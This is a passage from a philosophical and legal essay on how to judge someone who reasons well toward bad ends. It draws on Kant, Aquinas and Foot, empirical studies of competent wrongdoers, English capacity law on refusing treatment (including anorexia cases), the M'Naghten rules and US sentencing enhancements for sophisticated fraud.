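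Kant's second standard is prudence, which is skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being. He would call someone clever and cunning but, on the whole, imprudent if she is good at using other people and bad at combining her purposes for her own lasting benefit. The embezzler could fit this description if her money brings her mainly anxiety and other people's envy. But Kant thinks nobody can work out with certainty what would make them happy, since that would take omniscience, and he treats prudence as a source of advice rather than commands. If the embezzler enjoys her money, we can say little against her on grounds of prudence.

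Aristotle grants that a clever bad man can deliberate correctly and gain a great evil. In the same chapter he describes the opposite case, in which someone reaches a good result by a false step. Suppose the honest treasurer believes that the city allows clinics anywhere north of the river, and leases a building there. No such rule exists, but the building happens to have an old exemption, so the clinic opens. Her success doesn't make her reasoning good, and she will probably go wrong the next time she relies on that belief.

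Aristotle denies that either person deliberates excellently, because the clever bad man has a bad end and the lucky one's reasoning contains a false step. He also says that someone can deliberate well relative to a particular end without deliberating well in general, so the embezzler can still be credited with deliberating well in that limited sense.

Thomas Aquinas divides up the same territory in *Whether prudence can be in sinners?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He distinguishes three kinds of prudence:

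- *False prudence* finds suitable ways to reach an evil end. People speak of "a good robber", and in the same way they may call a robber prudent if he plans his robberies well.
- *Imperfect prudence* is real but incomplete. A merchant or a sailor may plan well for a good end that belongs only to his trade. Someone else may judge well about life as a whole and fail to act on the judgement.
- *Perfect prudence* deliberates, judges and acts well with a view to the good of a whole life. Aquinas thinks no sinner has it.

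The embezzler has false prudence when she sets up her sham company. When she bargains for cheaper heating on the charity's behalf, she has imperfect prudence, which Aquinas says good and wicked people can share. Both activities may draw on the same talents.

Aquinas uses the word "false" because her end seems good to her but isn't, not because there is anything counterfeit about her planning. He and Kant can therefore agree about her steps. They differ over whether to call someone's practical reasoning good when her end is wrong, which is partly a question of how much the word "reasoning" covers.

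Suppose two treasurers each record a $1,000 repair as $1,400, one to hide a theft and the other by mistake. The thief is the better bookkeeper but the less wise of the two, by Aristotle's contrast between skill and practical wisdom. Aquinas, in *Prudence, considered in itself*, explains why the ranking reverses when we judge wisdom instead of skill. Prudence has to guide action as well as thought, and the end matters most in action, so a defect in the end is the worst kind. A craft doesn't require good desires, so a craftsman needs some further virtue to use it well. An accounting course might help the treasurer who made the mistake, but it wouldn't correct the thief's aim.

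### Her act and her character

A clever plan doesn't make a theft any less wrong. How wrong it is depends on how much the thief takes, whom she deceives and who goes without treatment as a result. We also can't judge an act by its end alone, since a treasurer who forges a donor's signature to pay for a clinic does something wrong for a good purpose.

People can also do the right thing for self-interested or bad ends. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child he could easily cheat, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He treats his customers as he should, but he earns no moral credit for it. The embezzler likewise pays the charity's ordinary bills promptly so that nobody will look closely at the books. She is right to make each payment, but we have no reason to think better of her for it.

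Skill has more influence on how we judge the person. Kant argues that people shouldn't praise qualities such as courage, self-control and calm deliberation without qualification, because they can become very bad in someone whose will is bad. He writes that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous and "directly makes him more abominable in our eyes".

The word "directly" rules out the explanation that we hate cool villains because they do more damage. We can test this with two treasurers who each try to rob an account without knowing that it is already empty. One snatches the chequebook in a panic after losing heavily at cards, while the other has been preparing calmly for months. Neither can take anything, but most people would probably think worse of the second. A likely reason is that she had months to reconsider, so her attempt reveals more about what she cares about. If so, her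 coolness counts against her as evidence of how firmly she holds her end rather than as a fault in itself, which would explain why we admire coolness in a surgeon.

Courage raises a similar puzzle. In her essay *Virtues and Vices*, Philippa Foot asks whether a sordid murder, done for gain or to get rid of an inconvenient person, is an act of courage if the murderer must face real danger to carry it out. In passages that *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words* quotes, she accepts that the man is no coward, so he lacks a defect that another villain might have had. But one defect can limit the harm done by another. She borrows Aquinas's remark that a blind horse is better off if it is slow. Likewise, a murderer's timidity makes him, or at least his victims, better off.

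Foot resists concluding from one bad action that the murderer's courage isn't a virtue in him, because the same courage may help him do many good things for his family and friends. She compares courage to arsenic, in a passage that *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) quotes at length. Arsenic is a poison, but it doesn't act as a poison everywhere it is found. In the same way, courage is a virtue because it has the power to produce good action, but it is "not operating as a virtue" when the murderer uses it to kill. That is why people will readily say that the murder took courage but hesitate to call it a courageous act.

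A commenter on *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* objects that a Nazi who gives his life for his cause shows something admirable, even though everyone else would be better off if Nazis were spineless. Foot can agree that he has courage and is exercising it. She denies only that his courage is doing what makes courage a virtue. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words* makes the opposite objection, that the murderer is really a coward because he obeys his greed and ignores his conscience. This stretches the word "coward" too far, since a man can give in to greed and still walk calmly into danger.

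Foot's view seems right about people who use the same quality for good and bad purposes, as the embezzler does if her patience also makes her a good mother. It is less clear what to say about someone whose daring has only ever served crime. According to *Philippa Foot (1920-2010)* (2010), a follower of Aquinas could say that such a person has only the beginning of courage, an inclination that would have become the virtue if it had developed properly. That describes him better than simply calling him brave, and it still explains how he can do things a coward couldn't.

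### The danger she poses

Danger is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose a thief is after 100,000 dollars, and a failed attempt costs the charity nothing. The expected loss is the chance of success multiplied by the sum:

- Clumsy thief: 0.2 × 100,000 = 20,000
- Skilled thief: 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000

The two thieves want the same thing, but the skilled one is four and a half times as dangerous. Skill multiplies the expected benefit of pursuing a good end in the same way as it multiplies the expected harm of pursuing a bad one. If a clinic would be worth 100,000 dollars to the district, a treasurer with a 0.2 chance of opening it is worth 20,000 dollars, and one with a 0.9 chance is worth 90,000.

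The trustees can use this estimate to choose precautions before they decide what to think of the treasurer. If a rule requiring two signatures would cut the skilled thief's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, it would save an expected 60,000 dollars. The rule may be worth having even if the trustees think she is probably honest, but they would then have to multiply the saving by the probability that she isn't. An honest treasurer with a 0.5 chance of losing the whole fund through a bad lease would lose an expected 50,000 dollars, which is more than the expected loss from the clumsy thief.

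The calculation assumed that failure is harmless, which it often isn't. Let S be the loss if the thief succeeds, F the loss if the attempt fails, and p the chance of success. Then

expected loss = pS + (1 − p)F = F + p(S − F)

Greater skill increases the danger only if success would do more harm than failure. Suppose the thief means to break into the charity's safe with explosives. A successful theft would lose the charity 100,000 dollars, and a failed attempt would wreck 150,000 dollars' worth of the building. With a 0.2 chance of success, the expected loss is 20,000 + 120,000 = 140,000 dollars. With a 0.9 chance, it is 90,000 + 15,000 = 105,000 dollars, so the charity would be better off with the more skilful burglar. In most embezzlement, though, success is the worst outcome for the charity, so greater skill does increase the danger.

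Skill can also change what someone attempts. An embezzler who finds that she can take $100,000 without anyone noticing may try for $300,000, or do it again next year. If we treat S as fixed, we therefore tend to underestimate how dangerous skilled people are.

### How people judge skilled wrongdoers

If Kant is right about the cool villain, people should think worse of a bad person who is competent than of one who isn't. Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues tested this in 1998 by describing people with good or bad goals who were either competent or incompetent. People with good goals always made a good impression and those with bad goals a bad one. Competence strengthened the impression in both cases, so competent people with bad goals made the worst impression of all.

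*When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, 2016), however, points out a flaw in the descriptions. In one of them, Andrew is in a hurry but stops to help a woman whose car has broken down. In the competent version he finds the fault at once and gets the car going with an ingenious trick, while in the incompetent version he tries and fails. Participants may have liked the competent Andrew more because the woman's car was fixed rather than because of his ability. Similarly, they may have disliked the competent villains more because those villains did more damage.

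Landy and colleagues therefore told their participants how competent someone was without revealing whether he succeeded. In the first of these experiments, 99 students rated their overall impression of people described by two traits, such as "dishonest" and "skillful". In the second, 640 people recruited online read five short stories about someone pursuing a good or a bad goal. The table shows how much competence improved the impression, measured in standard deviations. (The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because each student rated every combination of traits, while each online participant read about only one.)

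| | Moral person | Immoral person |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits | 1.88 | 1.20 |
| Stories | 1.63 | 0.14 |

Competence helped an immoral person less than a moral one, but it didn't hurt. In the stories experiment, competence also raised people's estimates of how likely the character was to succeed, by about 2.9 points on a nine-point scale. Expecting success then improved the impression of characters with good goals by 1.79 points, and even of those with bad goals by 0.77. Landy and colleagues had expected something like this, because competence may be appealing whatever a person uses it for.

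The result changed when the researchers asked a different question. They told 113 students one thing about an acquaintance, for example that the person was dishonest, and asked whether the students would prefer that person to be competent or incompetent. The students wanted moral people to be competent and immoral people to be incompetent. In a 1992 study, Guido Peeters had similarly found that people want their friends to be practical and industrious but hope that their enemies aren't, although they want both to be trustworthy.

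People might prefer incompetent crooks because they want to be safe from them, or because they think crooks don't deserve the benefits of talent. To separate these explanations, Landy and colleagues described a man called Mike to 225 people and asked how learning about further traits would change their impression of him. When Mike was moral or only slightly immoral, they expected competence to improve their impression. When he was very immoral, they expected competence to worsen it, but the effect was small (0.21 standard deviations) and could have been due to chance (p = 0.073). They also expected incompetence to worsen their impression of the very immoral Mike.

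In a final experiment with 250 people, learning that an extremely dishonest or heartless person was competent made no reliable difference to the expected impression, but learning something good about the person's morals improved it.

These experiments are good evidence that people would rather wrongdoers lacked skill, but weak evidence that people think worse of skilled wrongdoers. This is roughly what we would expect if people judge how dangerous someone is separately from how bad they are. The experiments therefore support Kant's claim about danger more than his claim about abomination. But Kant was writing about coolness, not competence, and none of these experiments tested coolness separately. The characters were also invented, and the participants had nothing to lose. Landy and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves immoral may not want others to be moral, which seems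 plausible for an embezzler choosing an accomplice.

The separate judgements also affect one another. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) reports six studies with 1,567 participants, two of them preregistered (the researchers fixed their plans in advance). Participants rated people as less competent if they had, for example, committed a hypothetical transgression or cheated on a laboratory task, even though people generally believe that morality and competence are independent.

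Because of this habit, a trustee who catches the treasurer in a small lie may conclude that she isn't very able. He will then underestimate her chance of success just when he has most reason to worry about it. The opposite mistake is also possible. If people judge a professional mainly by whether she solves their problems, years of tidy accounts will make her seem more trustworthy than she is. The trustee would do better to judge her skill by her work and look for separate evidence of her honesty.

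### Giving advice to a wrongdoer

Suppose a colleague learns that the clumsy embezzler intends to write cheques on the audited account. He can see that the plan is poor, but whether he should tell her is a separate question. If she asks why it is poor and he answers honestly, he will also be telling her how to improve it.

A puzzle about murder helps to explain what kinds of advice he could give. In 1984 James Forrester pointed out that a violent murder is worse than a gentle one, so it seems right to tell a would-be murderer not to murder, but to murder gently if he does. Philosophers call the second instruction a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only to someone who violates another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes such obligations as being about making the best of a bad situation. It gives the example that if you have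 hurt someone's feelings, you should make amends.

Forrester showed that this sensible advice seems to imply something absurd. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
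5. Anyone who murders Jones gently murders Jones.
6. If a person ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, he ought to do the other.
7. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The conclusion contradicts the first line. Some philosophers deny that the fourth line follows. They read the second line as a ban on murdering without being gentle, which is a ban on a combination of acts, much as the wide-scope norm bans a combination of attitudes. Forrester thought this wouldn't work, because he took it as standard that a conditional obligation becomes a plain one once its condition is met. He suspected that the rule in line 6 was the mistake. Joaquin argues instead that the puzzle is badly formed, because obligations attach to commands such as "stop", not to descriptions of what someone does. He reports that there is no agreed solution.

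Rejecting line 6 seems the most natural answer when the subject is advice. Making amends to someone entails that you have hurt her, but nobody thinks that a duty to make amends is a duty to have hurt her. Similarly, Smith ought to be gentle because violence would cause Jones pain, but that pain gives Smith no reason to kill him.

For the same reason, Forrester's advice to "murder gently" is very different from the instructions that Kant's poisoner follows. The poisoner's instructions are good advice relative to his end because they make death more certain. "Murder gently" is for the victim's benefit. It may not help the murderer and may even hinder him, as it would Darwall's Jo, who wanted to kill Jay as violently as possible. So a means can be better because it serves the end better or because it does less harm. The advice the colleague might give the embezzler could do either, both or neither.

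| Advice | Does it help her get the money? | Does it reduce the harm if she does? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the account that the auditor reads | Yes | No |
| Take it from the furniture budget, not from the vaccines | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Take less, so that nobody notices | Yes | Yes |
| Give this up, because you will be caught | Only if she uses the warning to mend her plan | No |

The first piece of advice effectively makes him her accomplice. The second is like telling Smith to be gentle, and it is defensible if he can't stop her. If he can stop her by telling a trustee, he should do that instead of advising her on which budget to take from.

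Advice to take less is harder to assess because it reduces the harm if she succeeds but makes her more likely to succeed. Suppose her present plan has a 0.2 chance of getting 100,000 dollars, so the charity's expected loss is 20,000. If she followed the advice and tried for only 40,000, with a 0.6 chance of getting it, the expected loss would rise to 24,000.

The warning decent people are most likely to give her is that she will be caught. Whether it helps depends on how she reacts. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that it frightens her into giving up, and a 0.3 chance that she fixes the flaw and returns with a plan that has a 0.9 chance of succeeding. The expected loss is then 0.3 × $90,000 = $27,000, compared with $20,000 if he keeps quiet. He would have to be at least 78% sure that she would give up for the warning to reduce the expected loss.

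He can improve those odds by telling her that the scheme will fail but not why, and by saving the details for the auditor. He can also give her reasons against the theft that won't help her carry it out, such as what the district will lose.

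## How medicine and law separate reasoning from values

Unlike the embezzler's colleague, doctors and judges have to act on their judgements about a person's reasoning and aims. Sometimes they must assess how the person reasons while leaving aside what she wants.

### Capacity to refuse treatment

In England and Wales, an adult with mental capacity may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can't make a decision for herself if she is unable to do any one of these things:

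- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Doctors and judges start by presuming that a patient has capacity, and they assess one decision at a time. The Act forbids them to treat a patient as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

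All four abilities concern how a patient decides, so someone could have them all and still want something terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* calls this policy of assessing only how patients decide "value neutrality." On the usual view, the patient's relevant beliefs and values must be consistent, and she must be able to see which option best serves her ends. These requirements are close to what we have called coherence. A man who refuses a blood transfusion because he believes God forbids it can meet them, regardless of what his doctors think of his religion.

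The policy is a reaction to a time when doctors often assumed that anyone who rejected beneficial treatment was incapable. Some philosophers want exceptions. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert describe a severely depressed woman who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, although it has helped her before. Her refusal fits what she now cares about most, but they would call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge the choice irrational. The danger is that majority opinion would then decide how much suffering makes life not worth prolonging.

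A patient's welfare can also affect the verdict by changing the standard she has to meet. Some writers think a patient needs more ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it, because a mistaken refusal would do more harm. Critics reply that ability doesn't depend on the stakes. A cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is no worse at it when her place at chef school depends on the result. This is true, but we might still reasonably want better odds when more is at stake. Someone who raises the standard for this reason is protecting the patient as well as measuring her reasoning.

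### A woman who refused dialysis

Mr Justice MacDonald applied the Act in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015). The patient, C, had married four times and wanted a life that "sparkles", with good looks, men and expensive things. Within a year she had breast cancer and had lost her partner, her business and her home. She then attempted suicide, which damaged her kidneys. One doctor put her chance of recovering kidney function at 85 to 95%, though he thought recovery unlikely if it had not happened within three months. She refused dialysis, without which she would probably die within ten days.

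The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, but argued that she couldn't use or weigh her good prognosis. Two psychiatrists agreed, and one described her thinking as rigid and "black and white". If they were right, C was like Williams's drinker, because she was refusing treatment on the false belief that she would never get better.

MacDonald rejected this account. The medical notes showed that doctors had repeatedly told C her recovery was uncertain, so her pessimism had more basis in the evidence than it seemed. She had also told another psychiatrist that she knew she could get better but didn't want to. She had other reasons for refusing, including pain, exhaustion and fear of long-term disability. MacDonald distinguished someone who considers a fact and gives it no weight from someone who is unable to weigh it.

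A representative of the Official Solicitor, who acts for people who may lack capacity, asked C whether she would still refuse if she knew she was going to recover. She said yes. Like the trustee who sends his treasurer a price list, the representative was testing whether a different belief would lead to a different choice, though C only had to imagine the different belief. An answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than a real test, but it suggests that C's refusal didn't depend on a mistake about her kidneys.

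C's daughters also said the decision fit values she had always held. So the court had to know her ends to assess her reasoning, even though it wasn't judging those ends. Someone who knew nothing about C might have mistaken her indifference to a good prognosis for a failure to understand it.

MacDonald found that C had capacity, though he acknowledged that her reasons might horrify many people. He called the case finely balanced. He also doubted whether anyone could show that her attitude came from a personality disorder rather than ordinary stubbornness. His decision left the doctors free to keep trying to persuade her.

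### Anorexia and the value of being thin

C's values were unusual but recognisably hers. Value neutrality is harder to accept when a value seems to come from an illness. In studies published from 2003 onwards, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa and gave them the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a structured interview that measures understanding, reasoning, the ability to express a choice, and "appreciation" (accepting that the facts apply to oneself).

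The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the women scored about as well as healthy people, yet most intended to keep losing weight. They told interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends, education, work or even life. One said she hadn't minded dying but hadn't really wanted to: "it's just I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing".

The scores were surprising because in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia, the same instrument had identified limited competence in more patients than other methods, such as clinical judgement, did (Vollmann 2006, *But I Don't Feel It*). In Tan's study it seemed to miss problems that came out in the longer interviews, including effects on concentration and beliefs. But the study had only ten patients, too few for statistical analysis.

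Tan and colleagues suggest that the women had "pathological values", meaning values caused by a mental disorder. A patient with such values might lack capacity even though her reasoning is intact. This criticism would not apply to the man who refuses a transfusion, because no disorder produced his religion.

The proposal has several difficulties. Even if an illness causes a value, the value may not make someone worse at deciding. Illness can also teach people what matters to them. And psychiatrists define anorexia partly by an intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire comes close to saying that the desire causes itself. If having this desire were enough for incapacity, everyone with the diagnosis would lack capacity to refuse treatment, but doctors are supposed to assess patients individually.

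It can be hard to tell whether a value is authentically the patient's own in anorexia, though asking might help. Many people with anorexia fall ill so young that they have no earlier adult values for comparison, and some regard the illness as part of who they are.

Grisso and Appelbaum, who had both helped to develop the MacArthur instrument, replied to Tan and colleagues in *Appreciating Anorexia* (2006). They thought the existing criterion of appreciation could deal with such patients. Some of the women had said they would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. If a patient is convinced that treatment will make her disgusting, an assessor can ask whether that belief is distorted, without judging her values. This is a good answer for patients who refuse treatment because of such a belief, but it doesn't help with a patient who has no false beliefs and simply prefers death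 to gaining weight, like Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic.

Real patients may be less coherent than that. Hope and colleagues later argued that a woman with anorexia can feel fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The feeling may determine what she does. When a doctor asks why she refuses treatment, the only logical justification she can offer is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. She may have formed this preference during the conversation to give the doctor an argument he would accept.

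This seems more promising than the appeal to pathological values, because it identifies something wrong with how she decides. Her stated reasoning is valid, but it isn't what led her to refuse. However, an assessor has no reliable way to tell whether she really holds a preference or invented it for the doctor.

### What doctors and courts have done since

A larger study had more mixed results than Tan's interviews. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites the study, by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues, of 70 women with anorexia, who were 27 on average and had been ill for more than eight years.

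| | Full capacity | Diminished capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement | 46 | 24 |
| MacArthur instrument | 43 | 25 |

Not everyone with anorexia passes the instrument. The totals are close to the clinicians', but the two methods may not have picked out the same women.

The verdict can determine whether doctors may override a refusal. According to *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, coercive psychiatric treatment is justified only if the patient's capacity to consent is impaired and nothing less intrusive would prevent severe danger to her health or life.

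English judges have tended to find that patients with anorexia lack capacity. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* examines three cases, and the court found incapacity in all three. In one, Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that the patient's fear of gaining weight had become "the card that trumps all others". He later warned, in a passage that MacDonald quotes, against inferring incapacity from a bad decision. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* describes a 2023 case in which another judge found that an intelligent woman lacked capacity, although she knew she would certainly die if she kept eating so little.

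C also knew that she would die and valued something more than survival. One difference is that C could still respond to reasons. She had once changed her mind and accepted dialysis after an hour's conversation about her prognosis, with her father and a friend helping. A fear that overrides every other consideration looks more like an inability to weigh them. But the man who refuses a transfusion may also have a value that nothing could outweigh, and judges don't call him incapable. To distinguish him from the patient with anorexia, they seem to need some view about where a value came from or how it affects the person's thinking, and the Act gives them little guidance on either.

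*How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) argues that one court used circular reasoning under which anyone with the diagnosis would lack capacity. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) reports that an observer at a later hearing had the same worry. The patient, Pam, had argued her case eloquently, and the observer wondered whether anyone with anorexia could ever pass the capacity test. The post answers that anorexia can intrude deeply on thinking about food and weight while leaving thinking about other things, such as money, relatively unharmed. This explains how an eloquent person could lack capacity for one decision, but not what evidence would show that a patient had capacity for that decision.

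If a court finds that a patient lacks capacity, it considers her best interests, which include her wishes, and it may still decide against treatment. In two of the three earlier cases, the judges decided against forced feeding. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had or had recently had anorexia, and found broad agreement that compulsory treatment was right when it was needed to save a life. This is evidence of what many patients want on reflection, though it can't show that a particular patient lacks capacity.

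The dispute remains open in 2026. *Scoping review of end-of-life care for persons with anorexia nervosa* finds that ideas of capacity in anorexia vary widely and are often circular. *The ability to value* rejects judging patients by the content of their values and proposes adding a test of their ability to value. It starts from the fact that many patients want both to be thin and to stay alive. That is a better starting point than assuming a single overriding end, but people facing hard choices normally have conflicting values too.

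### Delusions and bad ends in criminal law

Criminal courts also separate false beliefs from ends, but with a different result. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten killed Edward Drummond, private secretary to the British prime minister, Robert Peel, apparently mistaking Drummond for Peel. M'Naghten believed the Tories were persecuting him and wanted to murder him. A jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law.

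The best-known part of their reply excuses a person who, because of a disease of the mind, didn't know what he was doing or didn't know that it was wrong. Another part concerns "partial delusion", in which someone is deluded about one matter and otherwise sane. The judges said he should be held responsible as if the imagined facts were real. A man who kills because he imagines that his victim is trying to kill him is therefore exempt from punishment, since he would have been acting in self-defence. A man who kills in revenge because he imagines that his victim has damaged his reputation and fortune is liable, since revenge would be no defence even if the injury had happened.

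Under this rule, the court in effect treats the killer's delusion as true and then judges his end. The first man wanted only to save his life, but the second still had a criminal end. The judges added that someone who kills to right an imagined wrong or bring about an imagined public benefit is punishable if he knew that he was breaking the law. M'Naghten himself might have been convicted under the rule about delusions, because even if the Tories had been plotting against him, Drummond wasn't attacking him at the time of the shooting.

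The Victorian psychiatrist Henry Maudsley objected that the rule requires a mad person to reason sanely from his delusion. The objection is serious because a disorder that distorts someone's beliefs may well also affect his judgement and self-control. English law now partly allows for this through the partial defence of diminished responsibility, which can reduce murder to manslaughter. It covers a killer whose recognised medical condition substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself. A disordered end could matter here if it came with one of those impairments, but a bad end alone is no defence.

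### Longer sentences for careful plans

Sound reasoning about how to commit a crime can lengthen the sentence for it. US federal judges consult guidelines that give each offence a level, and each level has a recommended range of months in prison. The guideline for fraud and embezzlement adds two levels if the offence involved "sophisticated means" and the defendant intentionally used or caused them, and it raises the total to 12 if it is still lower. The commentary defines sophisticated means as "especially complex or especially intricate offense conduct", such as hiding transactions through fictitious entities or shell companies.

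The treasurer who bills her charity through a company she secretly owns would probably get the increase, while the one who writes herself cheques probably wouldn't. For someone with no criminal record, the effect could be:

| Level before the increase | Recommended range | Level after the increase | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0–6 months | 12 | 10–16 months |
| 14 | 15–21 months | 16 | 21–27 months |

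The minimum level of 12 makes the difference largest for small frauds. These ranges are advisory, so a judge may depart from them.

Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the U.S. Sentencing Commission considered abolishing the increase but left that proposal out of the amendments it adopted in 2026. The increase therefore remains in the current guidelines. The commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) set 1 November 2026 as the date for the adopted changes to take effect.

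The guideline measures complexity, which is only a rough sign of skill. An embezzler who moves the money in one well-timed transfer may be cleverer than one who sets up five unnecessary companies, but only the second is likely to get the increase. The guideline already raises the offense level according to the loss, so the increase for complexity is not simply a penalty for doing more damage.

A better justification for a longer sentence is that complicated schemes are harder to detect. Suppose a simple theft carries a 0.8 chance of conviction and a sentence of 15 months, so a thief's expected sentence is 0.8 × 15 = 12 months. If using a shell company cuts the chance of conviction to 0.5, the sentence would have to be 24 months to keep the expected sentence at 12. This supports a longer sentence for concealment, but not for complexity that makes a scheme easier to discover.

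Premeditation plays a similar role in murder. In many American states, a deliberate and premeditated killing is first-degree murder. In England and Wales, the sentence for murder is always life, but significant planning can lengthen the minimum term the killer must serve, and a lack of premeditation can shorten it. As with the thief who prepares calmly for months, planning is evidence of how committed the killer was to his end.

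Premeditation is less useful as evidence of how bad the end was. In 1985 John Forrest shot his dying father in a North Carolina hospital because he couldn't bear to see him suffer. He had brought the gun with him, and the state's supreme court upheld his conviction for first-degree murder. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen imagined the opposite case, in which a man passes a boy on a bridge and pushes him into the river out of sheer cruelty. The man has planned nothing, but most people would think him much worse than Forrest. Under English sentencing rules, judges partly correct for this by considering ends directly. A killer's belief that he was acting out of mercy can reduce his minimum term, and killing for gain usually means a much longer one.

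### Why the treatment differs

| | Refusing one's own treatment | Harming someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning towards a strange or bad end | The decision stands | The person is guilty, and planning may lengthen the sentence |
| A false belief caused by a disorder | Others may decide, if the belief leaves the person unable to understand or weigh the facts | The person may be excused, if the belief would have made the act lawful had it been true |

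The difference depends mainly on who bears the harm. C's decision affected her own body, whereas the embezzler's affected other people's money and medical care. English law makes the same distinction with suicide. Attempting it has not been a crime since 1961, but encouraging or assisting someone else's still is.

One psychiatrist thought C's failure to put herself in her daughters' place was a sign of incapacity. MacDonald still found that she had capacity. He treated the decision as hers because it concerned her own body and mind, even though her death would hurt her daughters and other people.

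When a choice directly involves someone else, capacity law can require the decision-maker to understand its consequences for that person. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that a man known as JB had capacity to decide to have sexual relations only if he could understand that the other person must consent. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* describes how MacDonald revised his summary of the law in 2023 to take account of this decision.

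The two kinds of judgement also have different purposes. A court assessing capacity has to settle who will make a decision, and it needs a yes or no before treatment can go ahead or stop. When the court found that C had capacity, it was not approving her values. A sentencing judge is dealing with something already done, and has to decide how much the offender is to blame and how to deter others. The offender's ends are relevant to blame, and the methods used are relevant to both blame and deterrence.

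In both settings, sound reasoning makes a choice more fully the person's own, so C's doctors had to respect her refusal and the embezzler can't blame her theft on confusion. If the embezzler later needed dialysis and refused it because she would rather die than be poor, a court could respect her refusal because her reasoning was sound. Another court had lengthened her sentence for much the same reason.
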